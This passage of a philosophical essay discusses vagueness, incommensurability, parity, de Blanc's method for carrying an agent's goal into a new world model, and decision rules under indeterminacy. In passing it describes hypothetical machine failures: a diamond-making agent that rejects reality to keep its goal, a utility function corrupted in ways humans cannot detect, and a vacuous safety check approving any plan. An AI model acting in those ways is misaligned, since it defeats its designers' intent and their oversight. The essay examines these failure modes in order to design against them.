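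Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, avoids the contradiction by suggesting that a borderline large country may already be a better destination than one that clearly isn't large, so France could be better than Ireland without being large. A supervaluationist can't easily say this, because it makes France better than Ireland even on the reading where neither is large. Gustafsson also rejects another of Elson's examples, which compares sets by how many tall men they contain, because "contains more tall men than" is not the comparative of any adjective.

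Gustafsson still thinks the collapsing principle is implausible. Suppose baldness makes someone a worse cavalier, and two would-be cavaliers differ only in that one is clearly not bald and the other is borderline bald. The borderline man is clearly not better, but it seems indeterminate whether he is worse.

In the 2022 collection, Broome accepts that Elson's holiday example refutes the collapsing principle as a universal rule. But he considers the example contrived and suggests that the principle may still hold in common cases. The example is special because the countries tie on some readings but not on others. A goal that counts persons often produces such ties. Among the four beings, harming r is better than harming q on one reading and ties with it on the others. It is therefore super-false that harming q is better, and indeterminate whether harming r is better. An agent that relied on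 the principle would wrongly conclude that harming r is determinately better.

Carlson considered a weaker version, as did Herlitz and Andersson later in *A more plausible collapsing principle* (2018). On this version, if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is determinately either better than Y or equally good. France and Ireland satisfy this version, and it still rules out hard incommensurateness with vague edges. If every precisification gives a complete ranking, the weaker version holds automatically, because X is then at least as good as Y wherever Y is not better. But someone who believes in hard incommensurateness will deny that every precisification does so. Broome doesn't rely on the weaker version either, because he sees nothing to recommend it once the original has failed.

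The view that incommensurability is vagueness can be defended without either principle. Elson defends it in *Incommensurability as vagueness* by arguing that it explains most of the puzzling features of incommensurability. Broome now appeals to gradation. As the sweetener grows, the arts donation comes closer to being better, because it is better on more of the admissible weights. Hard incommensurateness doesn't provide such degrees by itself, although Broome grants that this is not conclusive. By contrast, Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, gives a formal model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability, so the two are compatible in principle.

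### A fourth relation

Ruth Chang agrees with Broome that we can compare options in hard cases, but thinks they can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Two careers are on a par if they differ in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value, and neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Lengths and weights can only be more, less or equal, and Chang argues that we have no good reason to expect the same of values.

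Chang's main argument for parity starts with a novelist and a poet, neither of whom is better than the other, and who are not equally good. Chang then imagines making the novelist slightly worse in one respect, again and again, until the novelist is clearly worse than the poet and therefore comparable with the poet. Chang holds that one such small change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Reversing the changes one at a time therefore leaves the pair comparable at every step, including the step that restores the original novelist. Since the original novelist is not better than the poet, worse, or equally good, there must be a fourth relation that makes them comparable.

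The chain of novelists looks a lot like the embryo argument, in which a millisecond never made a difference. Elson has suggested that it is a sorites argument, with "comparable" as the vague word. Chang replies that "comparable" could be vague only if one of the relations that make things comparable, such as "better than", were vague too. But Broome thinks "better than" is vague, so the chain won't persuade anyone who already explains the original pair by vagueness.

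### Whether hard choices are like borderline cases

Chang also argues that hard choices don't behave like borderline cases. If the actor Jason Statham is borderline bald, we can decide to call him bald, and that settles everything important. If you are torn between investment banking and interior design, deciding to call banking the better career doesn't settle the matter. Chang calls what remains unsettled a "resolutional remainder".

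In an earlier paper, Chang imagined a game in which Jack has to put Herbert, a borderline bald man, into either the "bald" pile or the "not bald" pile. Jack can choose arbitrarily and won't be troubled afterwards about whether he chose correctly. After a hard choice, though, people often remain troubled, even if they accept that either option was permissible.

Williams replies that Jack is untroubled because nothing depends on where Herbert goes. To test this, he describes a high-stakes case that is vague by design. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble Alpha's mind and body. A person called Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha will receive some luxuries beforehand, and somebody must later do forced labour in return. Alpha can choose Omega or an unrelated person called Beta to do it, but Omega would have to work twice as hard for twice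 as long.

If Omega is Alpha, Alpha ought to choose Omega, because whoever enjoys the luxuries should pay for them. If Omega is someone else, Alpha ought to choose Beta, who would suffer less. According to Williams, this choice has the three features that Chang finds in hard choices:

- **A small sweetener doesn't settle it.** If Beta had to work for 23 hours rather than a full day, it would still be indeterminate whom to choose.
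- **Alpha may choose either, but the choice has consequences for later ones.** Neither option is determinately wrong. But if Alpha treats Omega as the same person now and as a stranger later, no single reading makes both choices right.
- **Alpha has reason to remain troubled.** Williams calls this feeling angst.

He traces the angst to the way Alpha judges. By choosing Omega, Alpha in effect judges that Omega is Alpha. Someone else in the same position could just as well make the opposite judgement, and Alpha would have to call that judgement false. But both would have reached their judgements in the same groundless way, so Alpha must regard this way of judging as unreliable and is bound to wonder whether the choice was right. When little is at stake, as in Jack's game, nobody cares enough to worry.

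In a chapter of the 2022 collection, Chang rejects the appeal to stakes and feelings. For Chang, the remainder is an open question about value, whether or not it troubles anyone. A teacher who arbitrarily calls Timmy's finger painting more beautiful than Tommy's hasn't settled which painting is more beautiful, even though little is at stake.

Even so, Alpha's case is a serious problem for Chang's contrast. Alpha can't make it acceptable to put Omega to work just by deciding to say "Omega is me". Similarly, programmers can't settle whether it is all right to hurt q by declaring that q is not a person. "Person" is as vague as "bald", but much more depends on it morally. Chang can also reply that if sharpening a word leaves the moral question open, the word's vagueness can't be what made the question hard. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the problem lies only in language, but less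 of one to Williams, who argues that what Alpha ought to do is itself indeterminate.

The two views also disagree about sequences of choices. In Broome's example, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French forces in Britain. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe route to Britain and stays. The next day that route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. Each choice seemed permissible, but leaving by the dangerous route is definitely worse than taking the safer one he turned down.

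If the difficulty is vagueness, he has definitely made a mistake, because on every complete ranking either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. But it may be indeterminate which of his choices was wrong.

Chang thinks he may have done nothing wrong. On this view, hard choices let people change the direction of their lives, even at some loss. In 2005, however, Chang had used a similar sequence to argue that earlier choices must limit which of two options on a par a person may choose later. In the 2022 chapter, Chang holds that earlier choices can limit later ones only when the person has made a commitment, such as the student's commitment to his mother.

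A machine agent could face the same sequence if someone offered it a series of trades. If its programmers explain hard choices by vagueness, they should want it to remember what it has turned down, because two choices that each look permissible can together make a definite mistake. If they accept parity, they might let it take the loss, provided the options at each step are on a par.

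## Carrying a goal into a new model of the world, 1973 to 2026

A goal can be exact in one model of the world and become vague when the agent adopts a better model. A word that fitted one thing in the old model may fit two things in the new one equally well, as happened with the word "mass" in physics.

### Newton's "mass"

Newton's physics has one quantity called mass, but Einstein's special relativity has two that resemble it. A body's proper mass is the same for every observer, while its relativistic mass grows with its speed relative to the observer. At 60% of the speed of light, a body with a proper mass of 4 kg has a relativistic mass of 5 kg. The two differ by only about five billionths of a gram for a one-tonne car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, so nobody before Einstein had any reason to say which one they meant.

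Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, argued that nothing settles whether Newtonians used "mass" to refer to relativistic mass or rest mass. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) says that the word "partially refers" to both. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, credits Field with the idea of applying supervaluation to such cases. On Williams's definition, a name refers to a thing if it picks out that thing on every admissible reading, partially refers to it if it does so on some but not all, and fails to refer to it if it does so on none.

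Williams illustrates this with an invented name, "Lonis", which could equally well mean London or Paris. "Lonis is in England" is true on one reading and false on the other. "Lonis is in Europe" is true on both, so it is true even though nothing settles which city Lonis is. "Mass" works the same way:

| Statement | Proper mass | Relativistic mass | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass is the same for every observer | true | false | indeterminate |
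| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | indeterminate |
| Mass is the same for every observer, and momentum is mass times velocity | false | false | super-false |
| Of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum | true | true | super-true |

Newtonians believed all four statements. Suppose they had built an agent with the goal of keeping the 4 kg body's mass below 4.5 kg. If the body is moving at 60% of the speed of light, the agent has succeeded if "mass" means rest mass and failed if it means relativistic mass. If the goal is to pick the less massive of two bodies at rest, the readings agree, because the two kinds of mass are equal in a body at rest.

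Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend drew a more radical conclusion from the same history. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton 2010) quotes Kuhn's argument that Newtonian mass is conserved while Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy, so the two theories use the same word for different things. Feyerabend thought that physicists who accepted relativity had to abandon the classical concepts. An agent that took this view would have to give up any goal about mass.

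Norton argues that a word keeps its reference through a change of theory if there is nothing else nearby for it to refer to. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. The possible answers are far apart, so a small error doesn't change the conclusion. When the possibilities are close together, as with mathematical functions, even the slightest change in a description makes it refer to something else. "Mass" seems to fall between these extremes, with two candidates close to the old concept. How vague an old goal becomes therefore depends partly on what the new model contains.

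### A general procedure for translating goals

A machine that revises its own model of the world needs a general procedure for carrying its goal into the new model. In 2011, de Blanc proposed one for models with a finite number of states.

At each time step in such a model, the agent acts, the world enters a new state, and the agent observes something. The probability of each new state depends on the previous state and the action. The probability of each observation depends only on the current state, which the agent never sees directly. A model with n states, m actions and s possible observations therefore consists of m tables of transition probabilities, each n by n, and one s-by-n table of observation probabilities. De Blanc assumes the actions and observations stay the same when the model changes, because they belong to the agent's body.

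The agent has a utility function U for the states of its old model. To extend it to the new model, de Blanc looks for a map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc wants the map to meet three conditions:

- It depends only on the structure of the two models, so relabelling the states makes no difference.
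- If the models have exactly the same structure, the map pairs each state with its counterpart.
- If they have nearly the same structure, the map comes close to such a pairing.

To turn these conditions into a score, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. The paper writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly undo φ. Translating a new state into the old model with φ, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back with ψ should give an answer close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and a state and its translation should lead the agent to expect the same observations.

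De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p is the true distribution and q the approximation. It is zero when the two are identical and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. Let Tˣ be the transition table for action x and A the observation table, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The best maps are those that minimise

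Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the divergence between two tables is the sum of the divergences between their columns. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which would make the tables the wrong size to multiply. This version follows the paper's explanation in words.)

### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

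De Blanc searched for the best maps with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. It found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves. The best result of ten runs sends the new cells to the old ones with these probabilities:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
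| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end has a utility of 1 and the other cells have 0, so the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc considers this the intuitive answer.

The middle row is split evenly because of the corridor's shape. The new middle cell is two steps from each end, whereas each old middle cell was one step from one end and two from the other. If the new middle cell were old cell 2, one step left would take the agent to the left end, which it doesn't. If it were old cell 3, the same error would occur on the right. With the reverse map the program found, either choice would rule out something that actually happens, and the divergence would be infinite (or at least enormous, since the published figures are rounded).

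So 0.503 is a compromise between two imperfect matches. It is not the probability that the middle cell is really old cell 2, because the agent may already know everything about the corridor.

De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original, but this is much less true of the middle states than of the ends. The new middle cell comes back as itself with probability 0.276, and as one of its two neighbours with probability of about 0.7. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model with four states can't represent five distinctly.

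### Averaging the maps or supervaluating over them

The goal "stand at the right end" is easy to translate because both corridors have a right end. In our own variation on de Blanc's example, the agent's goal is to stand in old cell 3, and de Blanc's map gives the new middle cell a utility of 0.496.

Two sharp maps lie behind this number. The left map treats the new middle cell as old cell 2, and the right map treats it as old cell 3. They agree about every other cell:

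| New cell | Left map | Right map | De Blanc's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A supervaluationist would treat the two sharp maps as readings of "old cell 3". It is super-true that the fourth cell is good, but indeterminate whether the middle cell is. De Blanc's map in effect averages the two maps, making the middle cell about half as good as the fourth.

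If the agent can walk to the fourth cell without losing utility, it should go there on both approaches. But suppose it is standing in the middle cell and each step reduces its utility by 0.3. On de Blanc's map, moving is worth 0.7 and staying is worth 0.496, so it should move. Moving is also better on the left map, by 0.7 to 0, but staying is better on the right map, by 1 to 0.7. On the supervaluationist approach, it is therefore indeterminate which is better. If each step reduces utility by 0.6 instead, the answer still differs between the two sharp maps, but staying is now better on de Blanc's map, by 0.496 to 0.4.

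Averaging thus gives the agent a definite answer where the readings conflict, and the answer depends on the weights. The weights in de Blanc's map come from searching for a good fit between the two models, which has nothing to do with what the programmers wanted. The last digits are accidental too, because the corridor is symmetrical and the mirror image of the map, which fits equally well, would give the middle cell 0.503 instead of 0.496.

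Averaging can also produce a judgement that no reading supports. On de Blanc's map, the middle cell is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the fourth cell with 49.6% probability and the first cell otherwise. The gamble is better than the middle cell on the left map and worse on the right map, so "They are equally good" is super-false. But averaging never reverses a comparison that the sharp maps agree on. If one gamble scores at least as high as another on both maps, it also does so on any weighted average of them.

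A more serious problem arises when a goal depends on the positions of two things. Suppose the agent is supposed to stand in old cell 3 while a box stands in old cell 2, and both are now in the new middle cell. Each sharp map puts the agent and the box in the same old cell, so the goal is unmet on both maps. This link between the two positions is another penumbral connection. An engineer who translated the positions separately and multiplied the probabilities would get 0.496 × 0.503, or about 0.25, so the agent would receive a quarter of the full credit for an arrangement that fails on both maps.

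De Blanc's method can avoid this mistake by translating the positions of the agent and the box as one combined state. The old model would then have 16 states and the new one 25, and each additional object would multiply both numbers again. De Blanc concedes that the method is already impractical for large ontologies.

Averaging does better with goals that come in degrees. Suppose the agent wants to be as far to the right as possible, and the old cells score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The new cells then score 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 on the left map, and 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3 on the right map. On each map, one step to the right gains nothing, which seems to be an accident of translation. De Blanc's map removes this flat stretch by giving the middle cell about 1.5. An agent that compares the sharp maps will still keep walking to the right if it prefers acts that are better on at least one map and worse on neither,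 since every step to the right meets that condition.

### When a translation is a precisification

An agent that supervaluates over the two sharp maps assumes that each is an admissible way to make its old goal exact. Fine's stability condition provides a test of this assumption. It requires that statements already true or false keep their truth values when a word is sharpened.

Both maps preserve the truth of statements about the ends of the corridor, but not of some other statements the agent used to accept. In the old model, cell 2 was next to the left end and cell 3 was next to the right end. On the left map, the new middle cell counts as cell 2 but isn't next to the left end. The right map has the same problem with cell 3 and the right end.

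These failures don't necessarily disqualify the maps. Stability only requires that what was true stays true, and the old model was wrong about the corridor. Newtonians were also wrong to believe that one quantity was both the same for every observer and equal to momentum divided by velocity. If a translation had to preserve every old belief, an agent could never carry its goal into a model that corrected the old one.

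A more reasonable requirement is that a translation preserve the verdicts the old model got right. A brick has more mass than a feather moving at the same speed on either reading of "mass", and the two readings give the same result for every ordinary weighing to within the accuracy of any scale. Both readings pass this weaker test. But the agent has to use its new model to decide which old verdicts were right, so it can't run the test until it has made the discovery.

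The weaker test may also admit readings that de Blanc's map leaves out. In the four-cell corridor, "third from the left" and "second from the right" describe the same cell. In the five-cell corridor, the third from the left is the middle cell and the second from the right is the fourth. If the programmers meant "third from the left", only the middle cell is good, and the fourth is worthless. Once the agent admits this reading, no cell is good on every reading. The structure of the two models can't show which description the programmers meant, so whether the reading counts has to depend on something else.

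Stability can also preserve old mistakes. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, points out that a few hundred years ago "person" did not include slaves in several parts of the world. People today would consider a machine built on that usage a disaster. If the machine also had to preserve the clear cases of its time, it could never correct the error by making the word more exact.

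Pärnpuu also imagines a machine that looks after people's health and defines human beings by their DNA and normal body measurements. Later, it meets people with artificial limbs and computer chips in their brains. If its old usage didn't settle whether such people are human, stability allows both readings that count them as human and readings that don't.

Some changes of model leave a goal with only one reading. Scientists can sometimes connect an old term to a new one by what philosophers call a bridge law, as when they explain heat by the motion of molecules. Lewis (1970) argues in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that such a link can follow from the new theory together with the definitions of the old terms, so it need not be an extra assumption. If "temperature" means whatever makes thermometers rise and ice melt, and the new theory shows that the average energy of molecular motion does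 this, then temperature is that average energy. An agent with the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees then has only one reading to consider.

A word can also correspond to many things in the new model without being vague. In one of Pärnpuu's examples, different brain states can all be pain, even in the same person. If each state clearly counts as pain, the word is general, like "prime number", and the agent should group the states together rather than choose among them. Pärnpuu thinks "mass" belongs to the hardest class of cases, in which neither logic nor further observation connects the old concept to the new ones. Field's approach makes the case of "mass" look more manageable, because an agent can rely on whatever is true of both quantities.

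### When nothing answers to the word

Sometimes an agent discovers that its goal was about something that doesn't exist. Pärnpuu calls such goals "warrantless goals". One example is a machine's goal of finding Pärnpuu's sister, who doesn't exist. Another is the goal of a machine that someone in the Middle Ages might have built to eradicate disease by eradicating witches.

The witch machine may still have admissible readings of "witch". On each of them the word applies to nobody, so "There are no witches" is super-true. If the machine's goal is to minimise the number of witches, every plan scores zero on every reading, so all plans are determinately equally good. The semantics still works correctly, but the goal can no longer help the machine choose between plans.

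A word with no admissible readings is more dangerous. Suppose the programmers insist that "mass" stand for a quantity that is the same for every observer and also equals momentum divided by velocity. Relativity contains no such quantity, so no reading is admissible. Every statement is then super-true, because there is no admissible reading on which it is false, and also super-false, because there is none on which it is true. This includes both "The load is below 4.5 kg" and "The load is above 4.5 kg".

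Logicians call this vacuous truth, and ordinary software behaves the same way. In Python, the function that checks whether every item in a list is true returns "True" for an empty list. A safety check that approves a plan if it is harmless on every reading would therefore approve any plan if there were no readings. The subvaluationist rule, which requires at least one favourable reading, would approve nothing. A program that averaged the readings would have to divide by zero, so the programmers would probably notice the problem.

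Programmers can prevent the problem by making the agent check that it has at least one admissible reading before testing anything for super-truth. If it has none, the goal depends on a false presupposition, and calling statements about it true or false is misleading. Van Fraassen's method for names like "Pegasus" avoids the problem because there are always valuations to compare. An agent could treat the sister the same way, but the arbitrary assignments of truth values would not help it decide what to do instead.

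An agent may also refuse to accept that its goal no longer refers to anything. Pärnpuu describes Yudkowsky's example of a machine that makes diamonds, which its programmers have defined as carbon atoms joined in a particular way. The machine learns that the world consists of smaller particles, and it cannot find atoms in its new model. It might then conclude that the particles are an illusion and act for the sake of other possible worlds in which atoms are fundamental, keeping its goal but no longer caring about the actual world.

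De Blanc's method can't indicate when a word refers to nothing, because the search always returns its best map, however poor. An old model's state "a witch is present" might be matched to the presence of an unpopular neighbour if the new model had nothing closer. Programmers could reject any map whose divergence exceeds a set limit. The limit would have to be absolute, since the best map would always pass a limit defined relative to itself. But an absolute limit set too low would reject good translations along with bad ones, and de Blanc's example doesn't show where to set it.

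### Later criticism of the method

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms is doomed, or at least highly premature. The variation with old cell 3 gives this objection some support, since the algorithm produces a precise number even though neither corridor determines the answer.

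Another participant asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, given that D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) usually differ. De Blanc adds the divergences in both directions, so swapping the old and new models leaves the total score unchanged. But the choice of measure still matters, because this one penalises any map that rules out something the other model allows, and so favours hedged maps over sharp ones. A measure that added a fixed penalty for each wrong prediction might have favoured a sharp map, in which case the middle cell would have been worth either 0 or 1.

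Pärnpuu tests the corridor example by placing it in a wider world. The agent can still move only left or right, but it now sees a grid of four rows with four cells each and stands in the second row. Its goal of reaching the right end still makes sense. But if the top row has a fifth cell, the agent can never enter the rightmost cell in the world. "The right end" could then mean either the end of the agent's own row or that unreachable cell.

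Pärnpuu finds it unclear what the agent would do. But if those are the only two readings, going to the end of its own row is never worse than any alternative and is sometimes better, because it achieves the goal on one reading and nothing the agent does can achieve it on the other. De Blanc's method doesn't apply directly, because it requires the observations to stay the same, and the agent can now see things it couldn't see before. De Blanc lists changes of sensors among the unsolved problems, along with continuous models and time steps of different lengths.

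Pärnpuu also reproduces Stuart Armstrong's list of what might happen to a utility function in an ontological crisis. Armstrong thinks the most dangerous outcome is a new function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to detect. That difficulty is a practical reason to store the separate maps as well as any average of them. Programmers who see only the average, 0.496, can't tell whether the middle cell is moderately good or whether two translations give it very different values. De Blanc's paper doesn't describe the other local optima from the ten runs, but if some fitted almost as well as the best one, they would be worth keeping too.

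Researchers have begun to build agents that keep track of several possible goals while they learn an ontology. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes one for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. The agent knows which actions it can take but not what they do, and it has to work out what objects there are, how they behave and what earns a reward. It records candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses in ordinary language, and it writes a reward function as a computer program to use in planning. Its uncertainty is ordinary ignorance, because each game has a definite goal that further play can reveal. The agent in the corridor could keep a similar list of its two sharp maps, but exploring the corridor would never rule out either one.

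## Choosing when the readings disagree, 2010 to 2026

The agent in the middle of the corridor can keep both of its maps indefinitely, but it still has to walk on or stay put. If walking has a disadvantage, walking may be better on one map and staying put better on the other. Since 2010, philosophers have argued about what an agent should do in such a position. An agent needs a special rule only if its readings disagree about the acts it can perform.

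### When the readings agree about every available act

If the agent with the seven copied minds must choose between injuring one technician (plan B) and injuring two (plan C), it should choose plan B, which is better on every reading of "person". The online essay *Should you go with your best guess?* describes a similar rule for uncertain beliefs, called "maximality", under which we prefer one act to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility on every probability distribution we take seriously.

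The agent has reason to keep more than one reading even though the differences between them don't affect this choice, because readings that agree about the current options can disagree about a new one. If plan A becomes possible, an agent that kept only the reading "only beings with human bodies are persons" will switch off the copies without noticing any difficulty.

Readings can even rank every act in the same order and still differ in a way that matters later. This table gives minus the number of persons harmed on two of the readings:

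| Act | Every copy is a person | Exact duplicates together make one person |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off the copies | −7 | −1 |
| Injure ten technicians | −10 | −10 |

Both readings rank the acts in the same order. Now suppose the agent can no longer do nothing. It must either switch off the copies or start a faulty machine, which is equally likely to harm nobody or injure ten technicians. The machine's expected score is −5 on both readings. On the first reading, that is better than switching off the copies, but on the second it is worse. The agent therefore needs to store how bad each act is on each reading as well as the order of the acts.

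### Alpha's investment

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, works through a case in which the readings disagree. Peter van Inwagen's imaginary machine, the Cabinet, scrambles Alpha's mind and body. It is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha.

In this version, Alpha cares only about what happens to Alpha. Before Alpha enters the Cabinet, a broker offers a deal. If Alpha invests about $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. If Alpha declines, the money will pay for a last party. Williams assigns −100 to the life up to the Cabinet, +100 to further years of life, +100 to the riches and +10 to the party.

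| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, ordinary decision theory would give an answer. Alpha should invest, because investing would have an expected utility of 0 and rejecting would have −40. With these numbers, the same holds for any chance of survival above one in ten.

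The real Cabinet involves no such chance. Even if Alpha knows where every particle will end up, those facts don't settle whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha could use the share of readings on which they are the same person as a probability, but this would need some other justification, because the share is neither a frequency nor a measure of evidence. Williams thinks that someone who always invests when the prize is above a certain size, and never when it is below, must either think the question has a hidden answer or accept a non-classical theory of degrees of truth.

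### A belief and a utility for each reading

Williams, who calls precisifications "sharpenings", builds Alpha's state of mind from them. Alpha begins with ordinary degrees of belief about possible worlds, described particle by particle. Each reading then makes every vague statement true or false in each world. On a given reading s, Alpha's degree of belief in a statement q is the total belief in the worlds where q is true on that reading:

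P_s(q) = Σ_w c(w) · |q|_{w,s}

Here c(w) is Alpha's belief in world w, and |q|_{w,s} is 1 if q is true in w on reading s and 0 if it is false.

Suppose Alpha is only half sure of having to enter the Cabinet, because it may all be a bad dream. Alpha's degree of belief in surviving is 1 on the reading where Omega is Alpha, and 0.5 on the other reading, where Alpha survives only if it is a dream.

Utilities also depend on the reading. Alpha wants Alpha to be rich, so Omega's money has value on one reading and none on the other. Each reading therefore gives a set of degrees of belief and a utility function, and Alpha's state of mind is the collection of these pairs.

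Indeterminacy doesn't always make beliefs vary between readings. Williams invents the word "hails", which is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". Before the toss of a fair coin, the right degree of belief in "the coin will land hails" is 0.5 on both readings.

### Rules that look at one reading at a time

The simplest rule permits any act that is best on at least one reading. Brian Weatherson named it Caprice. Investing is best if Omega is Alpha and rejecting is best if not, so Caprice permits both.

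Caprice doesn't permit compromises that are second best on every reading. Williams imagines a patient on the border between life and death, and three possible treatments. He gives no numbers, but these fit his description:

| Treatment | Patient is alive | Patient is dead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap and mediocre | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Expensive and excellent | 10 | −6 | 2 |

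A doctor who thought the two possibilities equally likely would choose the mediocre treatment. Caprice forbids it because it isn't best on either reading. Maximality allows it because neither of the other treatments beats it on both readings.

Caprice would also allow the compromise if the doctor's set of belief-and-utility pairs included averages of its members, as such sets often do in theories of ordinary uncertainty. Williams leaves averages out because no precisification corresponds to a patient who is half alive, and he accepts the resulting ban on compromise. I find the ban hard to accept as advice for a machine, because programmers with a vague goal may well prefer an act that is fairly good on every reading of that goal.

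An agent can also follow Caprice stubbornly, for example by always acting on the same reading. Williams therefore adds the rule Randomize, under which the agent chooses each act with a probability equal to the share of readings on which that act is best. If Omega is Alpha on half the readings, Alpha invests with a probability of one half.

More cautious rules rank acts by how they score on their worst readings. Levi's rule first discards acts that aren't best on any member of the set, then, roughly, chooses the act with the best worst case. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, and later Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, proposed related rules for uncertain beliefs. In the Cabinet case, investing scores −100 at worst and rejecting scores −90, so Alpha should reject the offer if it compares worst cases.

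Here are the results for the Cabinet and for the agent's original choice among plans A, B and C:

| Rule | Cabinet | Copied minds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the readings equally | invest | B |
| Caprice | either | A or B |
| Randomize | an even chance of each | A or B, each with a chance of at least 1/3 |
| Best worst case | reject | B |
| Best best case | invest | A |

The chances in the last column are lower bounds because A and B tie on the reading where exact duplicates together count as one person, and Williams lets the agent pick freely if Randomize selects a reading with a tie.

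Randomize looks dangerous here because it gives the agent at least a one-in-three chance of switching off the copies, and the chance would be the same if there were seven million of them. The chance also depends on how we count readings. If the programmers split "only beings with human bodies are persons" into two slightly different readings, the chance of plan A goes up. Williams avoids counting by assuming a measure over the readings, but programmers would need a source for that measure.

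The worst-case rule takes account of how many copies there are, but it effectively treats a borderline case of survival as death. Alpha would reject the broker's offer however large the prize, because the prize is worth nothing if Omega is someone else.

The rule also compares scores across readings, which only makes sense if the scores share a scale. Adding 200 to both scores in the column where Omega is not Alpha would leave the preference on that reading unchanged. But the worst score for investing would then be 100 and the worst for rejecting would be 10, so the rule would favour investing. Alpha's values and counting persons both fix a common scale, but a goal that mixes art with the relief of suffering may not.

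All of these rules depend on which readings are admissible. One extra reading can make a new act permissible under Caprice or change the worst case, so if admissibility is vague, the rules' verdicts can be vague too.

### Elga's two bets

A rule can be acceptable for each choice taken alone but bad for a series of choices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used this to argue against the view that someone with little evidence should have a range of probabilities rather than a single one. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent would have a precise degree of belief that the next object will be toothpaste, even though having one seems silly.

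The argument uses two bets on some statement H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

You know that you will be offered A and then B, and that you'll learn nothing about H in between. You care only about money. Suppose your probability for H is the whole range from 10% to 80%. A is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, and B if it is above 40%. If we apply Caprice to each bet separately, you may refuse both. A worst-case rule applied the same way requires you to refuse both, since A loses $5 on average at 80% and B loses $7.50 at 10%.

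But refusing both leaves you with nothing, when accepting both would have earned you $5 whether or not it rained. Elga claims only that no perfectly rational agent refuses both. He doesn't claim that you must accept both, because someone who is confident of rain may reasonably prefer B alone.

You could avoid this by betting according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. You would then take both bets, but you would also have to put a price of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga asks how evidence too thin to justify a precise probability could justify a precise price. In a later correction, he accepted Sarah Moss's point that people who follow the midpoint rule don't always bet as if they had precise probabilities, which makes the rule look even worse.

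Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga establishes less than he claims. But indeterminacy can cause the same kind of loss. Suppose Alpha has invested, and the broker later offers to cancel the contract and refund half the money, which is enough for a mediocre party worth 5.

| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the first offer | +10 | −90 |
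| Invest, then cancel | +5 | −95 |
| Invest and keep the contract | +100 | −100 |

Investing is best on one reading, and once Alpha has invested, cancelling is best on the other. But investing and then cancelling leaves Alpha 5 worse off than rejecting the first offer, whoever Omega is. If Alpha randomizes separately at each choice, this happens a quarter of the time.

### Keeping a record or making up one's mind

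Williams's remedy is for the agent to keep a record of the readings it has not ruled out, which at first includes all of them. After each act, the agent removes the readings on which that act was not best, and later acts must be best on at least one remaining reading. If Alpha invests, the only reading left is the one on which Omega is Alpha, so Alpha must turn down the refund.

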